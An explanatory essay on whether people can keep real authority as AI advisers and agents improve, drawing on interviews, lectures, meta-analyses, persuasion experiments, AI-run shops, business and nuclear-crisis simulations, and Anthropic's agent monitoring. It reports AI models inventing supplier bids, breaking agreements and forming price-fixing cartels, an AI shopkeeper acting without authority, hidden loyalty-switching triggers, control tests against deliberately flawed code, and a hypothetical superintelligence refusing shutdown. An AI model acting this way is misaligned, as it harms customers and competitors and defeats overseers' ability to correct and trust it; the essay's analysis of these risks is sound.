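Business owners and government ministers would be better placed to stay in authority if AI could honestly explain their options to them. The researcher Carl Shulman argued for such AI advisers in a two-part interview on Rob Wiblin's podcast, 80,000 Hours, in 2024. He thinks they could greatly improve government while working towards goals that people set, and he uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how.

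The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, so in Shulman's view it would have been worth spending $100 billion in one year to prevent a pandemic the next. Good forecasts might have persuaded governments to spend it. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials had career reasons to play down the outbreak. An adviser could have warned their superiors what an uncontrolled epidemic would do to the leadership's reputation, and the officials could have protected themselves by saying they had followed its advice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test was failing. An adviser the president trusted could have told him how this would affect his chances of re-election and which objections to overrule.

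The same AI adviser could have recommended ways to speed up vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production before the trials were over, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks spending ten times as much would have been justified. He also imagines the adviser recommending challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and listing in advance the committees and paperwork that would delay them. In each case a politician sets the goal, which may be a selfish one such as winning an election, and the AI works out how to reach it.

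Wiblin objected that politics is a contest for power as well as a search for answers. An opposition party that would gain from a vaccine's delay could ask its own AI how to cause one. Shulman replied that most people would find this appalling if they saw it, and that such tactics work mainly because voters blame the wrong party. If even 5 per cent of voters asked an honest AI who was responsible and voted accordingly, they could decide elections. He also accepted that a regime might use AI to strengthen loyalty to its doctrines and delude its own leaders, though his best guess was that AI will do much more to spread the truth than to hide it.

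All of this assumes that people can tell which AI is honest. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer, and a minister who can't evaluate advice about a vaccine or an interest rate can't detect a clever lie by reading it. But she could have experts test the adviser. Shulman suggests that rival parties and countries each train a model to predict events accurately and then compare the answers. If models built by people who distrust one another agree, a minister has some reason to believe them, much as people have more reason to believe scientists about the age of the dinosaurs because scientists of different religions agree on it.

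Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. A minister might therefore use a weaker AI that she trusts to question a stronger one that she doesn't. To find out whether such checks work, researchers could train an AI to lie and see whether the checks catch it. Shulman describes an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Researchers there had GPT-4 write code with hidden flaws, and tried procedures for getting useful code out of it without letting a flaw through. The procedures helped but did not catch everything.

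These tests work best where there are many separate cases. A model could predict the careers of a million workers, and each career would provide a fairly independent test. Recessions provide far fewer, because the world has only one economic history and its parts are connected. An adviser could have an excellent record on small questions but hardly any on the decisions that matter most. A country that is behind in AI may also be unable to train its own model for comparison, and Shulman warns that a model bought from someone else could contain a hidden trigger that changes its loyalties. Most voters couldn't check this themselves, so they would have to trust auditors from their own side.

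Suppose the tests succeed and the minister knows her adviser is honest and nearly always right. On yes-or-no questions it is right 99 per cent of the time, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 decisions they disagree 206 times. The adviser is right in 198 of those cases and she is right in 8, so even when she feels sure it has made a mistake, she should usually do as it says. If she does, she is no longer making the decisions, even though nobody has deceived her and she is behaving sensibly.

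Publicity would also push politicians to follow the AI's advice. In Shulman's account, everyone can see what the honest AI recommends, so a politician who rejects its advice looks much worse if things then go wrong. This pressure is part of how the AI would improve policy, but it would also discourage politicians from acting on sound doubts. An official in Wuhan who follows the AI to protect his career, for example, is already ratifying its decision rather than making his own.

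People could approve the AI's choice of means and still choose the ends themselves. A central bank's board might let the AI set the interest rate and keep the inflation target for itself, but an AI this capable would have advice about the target too. Shulman expects AI to help with moral and political questions, partly because bad values often rest on false claims about facts. He gives the example of men who argued for barring women from a profession because women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, no bar would have been needed. An AI that exposed such mistakes would help people, but if they came to accept whatever target it recommended, they would be approving its choice of ends as well.

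### A right that doesn't depend on being clever

If an AI adviser always has the better answer, a board can hardly defend its authority by pointing to its skill. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, defended human authority on other grounds in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, as his personal view, under the title *The Silent Consensus*. The title refers to a belief, common in the AI industry but seldom stated openly, that people will inevitably cease to be the main actors in world affairs. In the hopeful version of this belief, benevolent machines run companies and governments better than people could, and people sit back and let them.

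Ball replies that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. People have lives that can go well or badly, and they bear the consequences of their own choices. They also built the civilisation that the machines would take over, including its morality and law. He thinks human authority rests on that history rather than on superior intelligence.

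Democracies already let citizens vote without requiring them to prove their knowledge or intelligence. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep people from voting, but Congress eventually banned them. No democracy takes the vote away from citizens who know little about economics. This principle is attractive, and it counters the claim that superior intelligence alone gives AI a right to rule.

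Ball's argument supports citizens' right to decide whether an AI may set interest rates, but it doesn't show that a person has to make every important decision. A wise neighbour has no right to run other people's lives, but surgeons, pilots and central bankers hold their positions because of their judgement, and ought to lose them if it proves bad. If citizens voted to let an AI set interest rates, and could later vote to stop it, they would still be governing themselves. The argument is much stronger against a transfer of authority that they couldn't undo.

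The appeal to history is less convincing, since an eighteenth-century landowner could also have pointed to everything his ancestors had built. One commenter on Millidge's essay uses the aristocracy to argue for the opposite conclusion. Individual landowners often gained from industry, he says, and in time came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance; people could come to see sophisticated AI systems in the same way. Another commenter jokingly asked whether, in that case, he could have all of the first one's belongings. His objection is serious, because people who resolve to value whoever wins will approve of any outcome. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* also imagines people and AI sharing power to the benefit of both. The case for sharing power depends on whether AI systems have interests of their own, since if they don't, people would be giving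 up authority for nobody's sake.

None of this establishes what will happen. Ball describes how competition could lead companies to gradually disempower people. He doesn't think this is inevitable, but rights can help prevent it only if somebody enforces them.

Enforcement would become harder once armies and police forces were mostly machines, because machines that always obeyed the same general would not refuse to join a coup. Shulman therefore wants military AI to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Rival parties would audit the systems together, and a large majority would have to approve the systems' rules. He also suggests that countries might hold elections more often when technology is changing very quickly.

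The drawback of this protection is that it would give AI some authority over who governs, at least in a crisis, because machines that refuse illegal orders have to judge which orders are illegal. In Latin America, as Shulman says, presidents, congresses and supreme courts have sometimes each claimed to be in the right, and the army has settled the matter by picking a side. An automated army built to defend human self-government would face the same choice.

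Ball's own remedies might also leave few people in charge. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture in The Harvard Salient, says he proposed setting clearer limits on what AI systems can do, restricting some knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine warns that this would create a monopoly run for the benefit of the companies inside it. Humans would still hold authority under such an arrangement, but most people would have no more of it than if AI systems were in charge.

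### Going slowly, or not building it

People might also keep authority because they are slow to give it up. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that boards may be reluctant to replace a chief executive with an AI, even if the AI decides better and faster. The company could then move only as fast as its human boss could work out what he wanted. The history of automation gives this idea some support. People have repeatedly expected machines to cause mass unemployment, and working hours have fallen much less than the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined. A sceptic who also rejects the concept of superintelligence, as the essay in Persuasion does, could reasonably expect people to have decades to adapt and to go on supervising AI much as they supervise other powerful technologies.

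Shulman thinks this history is misleading. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he recalls that offices once employed people, known as computers, to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but the economy has not grown to match. In his view, computers changed the economy slowly because they could do only a small part of its work and people still had to do the rest. An AI that could do all of a manager's job would not have this limit, and firms would be especially keen to use it because managers earn high wages. If the law required humans to make certain decisions, Shulman expects that they would rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations.

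The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will still require people for some part of each important job. As long as it does, adoption should be slow and people will keep a good deal of control by default. Current AI is weak at judgement, which supports the sceptics for now. But slow adoption will keep people in authority permanently only if they use the time to write rules and preserve their skills.

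A more drastic proposal is not to build superintelligence at all. In December 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that every other alternative he knew of to handing control to AI was either at least as bad or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AI will help them find one.

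Several of the safeguards above are unstable in the sense that the people who maintain them keep having reasons to abandon them. Shareholders earn more by leaving a good AI manager alone, ministers avoid blame by following a good adviser, and firms that insist on human judgement may lose business to those that don't. But such arrangements can still last. Politicians have a reason to cut interest rates before every election, yet many countries have kept their central banks independent for decades, because interference is conspicuous and voters and investors punish it.

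Human authority would collapse only if such corrections failed too. They seem likely to fail where people must form their own view on thousands of decisions, because nobody would notice when people stopped doing so. They seem less likely to fail for a few conspicuous rules, such as a ban on letting AI start a war or change the constitution, if people could still enforce them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Mowshowitz and thinks people should keep control of very capable AI and could use other AI to help them do it.

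Mowshowitz's preferred course faces the same objection, because if every country agreed not to build superintelligence, each would have a reason to build it secretly. Shulman opposed the voluntary six-month pause that an open letter called for in the early days of ChatGPT, because the most careful companies would have stopped while the least careful gained ground. He also thinks a pause would do more good later, once AI is speeding up its own development and the difference between two months and six could decide whether people make it safe. He is more supportive of a binding agreement among the great powers. Inspectors would at least have something to check, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a general's failure to think about an order.

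Millidge proposes a narrower ban, on AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight. He would allow agents that carry out limited tasks, such as running one business process. He believes there is little commercial demand for the systems he would ban, and points out that regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering. A LessWrong commenter disagrees about demand, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. This seems right, at least for important decisions, since pursuing long-term goals is most of what a chief executive does. Millidge expects some AI to escape human control eventually, and sees restrictions as a way to gain time until people can keep up with AI by merging with machines.

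Some people oppose a long pause in AI development because humanity could suffer a different catastrophe during it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity itself would cause almost all the grave dangers of the next thousand years, and that if it could enforce a lasting pause, it could probably deal with those dangers too. This is a good reply to the objection, but it gives no reason to think governments will agree to a pause. People alive today would also miss out on any cures a superintelligence might have found for them.

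### If a superintelligence leaves people room

Even if somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can overrule, it might decide to leave people alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats something like this as a likely outcome. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. Looking after them would take a tiny fraction of its resources, so it would need to care about them only slightly. Similarly, people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took little effort and carried no risk. The superintelligence might also aim not to coerce people, and their decisions would then remain their own. The essay compares this to physics, which governs every atom in a person's body without forcing her to choose anything.

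The outcome could depend on exactly how much the superintelligence cares about people. A reader of the essay objected that humanity would die out if it cared a little less and would have a real share of power if it cared a little more. Even in the essay's fairly hopeful version, people would receive only a tiny share of the resources in a reachable universe of about four billion galaxies, which would limit what they and their descendants could become.

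The comparison with physics also overlooks that a superintelligence, unlike gravity, could have aims and predict people's decisions. For example, it could foresee how a central bank's board would respond to different forecasts and show the board the ones that would lead to the result it wanted, without threatening or lying to anyone. To leave people room to decide, it would have to avoid steering them as well as commanding them, and they would have great difficulty telling whether it was steering them.

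If a superintelligent AI refrained from overriding a central bank's board, the board's authority over the interest rate would be real, even though the AI could have intervened. Similarly, the British Parliament could legally take back the powers it has given to the Scottish Parliament, but Scottish ministers still decide how Scotland runs its schools.

Scots, however, also elect members of the British Parliament, whereas nobody would elect the superintelligence. It would choose which decisions to leave to people, and they would have effective authority over only those. With no realistic way to take back control, humanity would already be permanently disempowered by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, however rarely the superintelligence interfered. It might let people set interest rates, elect governments and perhaps even fight small wars for thousands of years, but still refuse to be switched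 off if they voted for that.

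## Experiments on people and AI deciding

Nobody can run an experiment with a superintelligence, but researchers have run hundreds with weaker AI. In most of them, people do the same task either alone or with an AI's help, and in some the AI also does it alone. In other tests, researchers put AI models in charge of a small shop, or of an imaginary state in a nuclear crisis.

### Whether a person adds anything

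Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The researchers compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average human-AI pair at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results.

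People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, and an experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues helps explain why. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI by itself. Other participants from the same pool classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. They scored 81 per cent alone, already better than the AI, and 90 per cent with its advice.

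The difference lies in what people do when they and the AI disagree. Suppose a participant can't tell which of them is right, and sides with the AI in a fraction *f* of their disagreements. If the AI is right with probability *A* and she is right with probability *H*, the pair is right with probability

*fA* + (1 − *f*)*H*

This always falls between *A* and *H*, so someone who chooses blindly can never improve on the better of the two. The hotel result is what we would expect if participants had sided with the AI in about 78 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random. No value of *f* produces the bird result, so participants there must have had a good idea of when the AI was wrong. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, at least one of the two, participant or AI, was right about 95 per cent of the time, so 90 per cent was close to the best possible score. The same calculation gives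 a maximum of 88 per cent for the hotel reviews, and participants scored far below it.

The other experiments followed the same pattern. Where people were better than the AI, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the pair tended to do much worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust an AI's answer. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much as a board does, so these results mostly show the effects of leaving the final decision to people.

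The type of task mattered too. When participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to write or design something, the pairs seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results this could be chance. One likely reason for the difference is that a writer can leave the routine passages to the AI and supply the ideas herself, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then had to pick one.

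Nearly all of that evidence comes from older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, with almost no overlap in studies. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), which means the average assisted person would outscore about 70 per cent of unassisted ones. But they again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error of the two reviews overlap, so people have not necessarily become more of a hindrance, but the update establishes that the problem persists with a much more capable kind of AI.

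The newer estimate has weaknesses. Fewer than one in ten of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and only those can show whether adding a person improved or worsened the AI's performance. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes months or years, the strongest models of 2026 are probably rare among the systems tested.

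Both reviews suggest that the human reviewer's position is insecure. An organisation that must keep a person in charge, perhaps because the law requires it, should usually give that person an AI to work with. An organisation that is free to choose will compare the person and AI together with the AI alone. Where the AI is the better judge, the organisation will often find that removing the person improves the results, even before it counts the saved wages. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task and fewer will resemble the bird task. More reviewers will be like the insurer's employee, whose corrections did more harm than good once the AI got better.

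Dividing the work might preserve a useful role for people. In the newer data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, measured both against people alone and against whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had fixed in advance who would do what. A division of labour would also give the AI effective authority over its own part, so people's influence on the decision would depend heavily on which part they kept.

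### Deference in the laboratory

These experiments also provide some evidence that people do not automatically defer to AI. Participants scored lower than the AI, largely because they kept overruling it even though it was usually right. In the hotel experiment, participants scored 69 per cent, but would have scored 73 per cent by copying every AI answer.

Someone who wants accurate decisions would conclude that these people deferred too little, but the same figures are less reassuring to someone who cares about who decides. Participants sided with the AI in 78 per cent of disagreements and couldn't tell when to defer, so they were hardly exercising judgement in the other 22 per cent. Other studies have found that people rely too heavily on AI suggestions and look no further, or that they ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. Vaccaro and colleagues mention both habits as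 possible reasons for the pairs' poor results.

The participants were mainly people such as doctors, students and online workers doing short tasks. A judge who must sign a sentence, or a minister who must defend a budget, has more reason to check an AI's advice, but also more reason to blame it if things go wrong. Average results from online workers can't show which motive would be stronger in a ministry.

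The laboratory AI was also wrong often enough for people to notice. People would probably overrule an adviser less often if it made only one mistake in a hundred, because they would have far fewer reasons to.

### When the adviser can change the decider's mind

In the cases discussed so far, the AI only offered an answer, which the person could accept or reject. An AI that can argue for its answer might influence her more deeply. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior keeps real control over the decisions she understands well enough to have her own view. A persuasive adviser can change that view. An official setting interest rates would then vote sincerely, and could truthfully tell an auditor that she had thought about the matter and made up her own mind, even though she would have voted for a different rate if the AI had argued for it.

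*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI models with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

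The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 87 members of the public, selected through a persuasion tournament with more than 1,100 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

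| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

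The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants had almost no ability to tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

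In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about elections, where months may pass between a conversation and a vote, but less so about boards, whose members might discuss a proposal with an AI in the morning and vote in the afternoon. If they vote to merge two companies, that decision stands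 even if they later return to their old opinions.

Board members also differ from these participants in that they know the subject, talk to one another and can ask their staff to check a claim. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The experiments involved strangers exchanging text, so an AI might have less of an advantage over a trusted colleague speaking in person.

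The finding about length also suggests an easy precaution. A board could require its AI to submit one short page of its most important claims, and give members a day to check them before anyone discussed the proposal. That would remove the advantage the researchers identified, though a superintelligence might have others. Even the AI they slowed down argued about as well as some of the world's best debaters.

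### An AI behind the counter

If an AI can run an organisation by itself, the owners may not need a person to act on its advice. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, tested this on a small scale by having a version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

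Claudius lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It bought metal cubes because the staff found them funny, then sold them at a loss. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a day or so, it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

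A second phase used newer models and better software. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that had spread to New York and London and now rarely had a loss-making week. The most useful change was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The company also gave Claudius an AI "chief executive", which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. They ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other. A board using one AI to supervise another would need to take care that they didn't make the same mistakes.

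People still had to intervene. The two AIs were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed months earlier, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried, without authority, to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a questionable vote about the chief executive's name, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this. It could not pay for anything without going through a person. The sums were small. Andon Labs reported a little over $14,000 in total sales from seven machines in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

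In spring 2026, Andon Labs moved its experiments to an ordinary shop. It gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on the shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna muddled the staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Early press reports relayed by the Retail Owners Institute put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. One of Andon Labs' founders said Luna could do each of a manager's tasks separately but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

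A café in Stockholm had similar trouble with its AI manager, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The AI then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas decided to display the strangest purchases on a shelf. The programmer Willison (2026) relays this account from Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

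Andon Labs describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is nearly true of daily operations. But the San Francisco employees legally work for Andon Labs, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the company guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. It can also end the experiment. People therefore keep the decisions that would be hardest to undo, although Luna in practice decides what the shop sells.

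These projects are more demonstrations than experiments, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the software at about the same time, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison.

### Higher profits and worse conduct

Simulations allow fairer comparisons. In Vending-Bench 2, a test built by Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with difficult suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the main score averages five such years. Of three leading models in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's model with $5,478 and OpenAI's with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

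That summer, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average closing balance of $11,182 in a version where models compete with one another. That balance includes any money the model started with, and the competition makes it hard to compare with the earlier scores. Still, the models have clearly become better at making money than the one that gave away metal cubes.

The models made some of their money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that a rival OpenAI model proposed a minimum price to the others and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model that formed price-fixing cartels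 in nine of twelve runs of the company's other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

The instructions encouraged some of this, since the models in the summer contest had only one goal, to make more money than the others. A firm could give better instructions and check whether the AI followed them. But a business owner who looked only at the bank balance would have had good reason to leave Opus 5 alone, because its cheating showed up as a profit. A year earlier, in 2025, people had to stop an AI manager from being too generous, and that fault was much easier to notice because it showed up as a loss. Cheating would also be costly for a firm to correct if its competitors had copied it.

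### Models at war

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from about thirty options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident made a chosen move more aggressive.

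At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Models threatened attacks on the enemy's homeland in 76 per cent. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minor gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, though losing models sometimes reduced their violence.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme step that an accident then escalated. Even so, one of those steps was already a campaign of nuclear strikes.

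GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models, but with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. The deadlines came with different stories, and other details in those stories may have contributed. But if the wording of a scenario can make a cautious adviser reckless, the official who writes it has a good deal of influence over the advice. A president might think the advice was neutral when it actually reflected his staff's assumptions about how much time was left.

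The game favoured aggression. Every match produced a winner, and in at least one scenario the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. The states were fictional, so no real people would die and the models would not have to answer for their decisions. Payne did not test human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. He also says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

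The likelier danger comes from leaders asking AI for advice. If a model advised the way these models played, it would leave concessions off its list of options, and a leader short of time might not think to add them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with concessions from both the United States and the Soviet Union. A leader who chose freely from an AI's list would still have formal authority, but the AI would already have excluded some of the decisions he might have made.

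### Decisions without an answer key

To find out whether a person improves on an AI, researchers need a way to score the results. They can check whether a hotel review was fake or whether a shop made money. But they can't score an interest rate decision until somebody decides how much unemployment is worth accepting for lower inflation, and two people who disagree about that could grade the same decision differently after seeing the same results. The finding that AI often does better without a person applies to the work that comes after such a choice, and is little evidence about who should make the choice. The persuasion experiments did use questions without agreed answers, but they measured whether people changed their minds, not whether their new views were better.

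The stakes were also far lower than in government. Participants risked a small bonus or a few minutes of their time, and even Luna's $100,000 would be a tiny fraction of a ministry's budget. Most sessions were short, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

Extending the results to superintelligence is harder still. Every AI in these experiments made mistakes that people could recognise, at least afterwards, so the researchers could tell when people were right to overrule it. With a superintelligence, they could wait to see whether its forecasts came true. But if it advised a government to go to war and the government refused, nobody would find out what would have happened if the government had gone to war.

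## What firms, governments and laws do now

The companies that build AI have probably handed more of their own work to it than anyone else has. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this figure, along with measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

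### What it means for Claude to lead

The word "leads" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task.

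Suppose a researcher wants to know why a training run has slowed down. At AL3, she would tell Claude which records to read and which fixes to try. At AL4, Claude would choose these itself and she would review the result. At AL5, the AI would notice the slowdown, fix it and put the fix into use without being asked. Anthropic says that none of the work it measured has reached AL5. More than 90 per cent is at AL3 or AL4, with close to two-thirds still at AL3.

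The researcher at AL4 is in much the same position as the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. She has formal authority over the whole task and has chosen its goal, while Claude has effective authority over much of how the work gets done. Whether she has effective authority over the result depends on whether she could tell a good fix from a bad one. The scale doesn't measure that, because a supervisor who reads every line and one who glances at the summary both count as supervising.

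The rating method is another weakness. Anthropic had its own models judge how much of the work Claude had done, using internal records such as Slack messages. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution. If it did so equally in February and August, the estimated level would be too high, but the rise would still be real. The rise would be doubtful if employees had merely become more likely to mention Claude when they wrote about their work.

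People at Anthropic directly see very little of what its AI agents do. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

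Anthropic's staff keep formal authority over every action because they can change the monitors' rules or shut the agents down, but in nearly every case software determines whether the action goes ahead. This is not alarming in itself, since bank employees don't check each card payment either. It does mean that human control depends on the monitors detecting the right things, and a monitor built on a model similar to the agents' could miss the same problems they do, as happened with the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive.

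### How much faster the work goes

METR, an outside group, checked some of this by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, the 26 per cent that Claude leads does not include the most important work.

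METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, saying its small sample and framing made it a poor guide to risk.

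Exaggeration may explain much of the gap between 12 and 2, but some of it could be real. Anthropic says that human review of code has become its bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

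1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If human review takes 20 per cent of a project's time and AI does the other 80 per cent twelve times as fast, the project finishes 3.75 times as fast. Review then takes up three-quarters of the project's time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would finish only five times as fast as before.

The insurer in the earlier example had to weigh how much money human review cost, but AI companies racing each other mostly lose time to it. Review takes up a larger share of the total time with every improvement in the AI, so a manager who wanted to go faster would look at review first. She could hire more reviewers, let AI do the first reading, or decide that some code no longer needs a human reader. Of these, only hiring more reviewers would leave people with as much effective authority as before.

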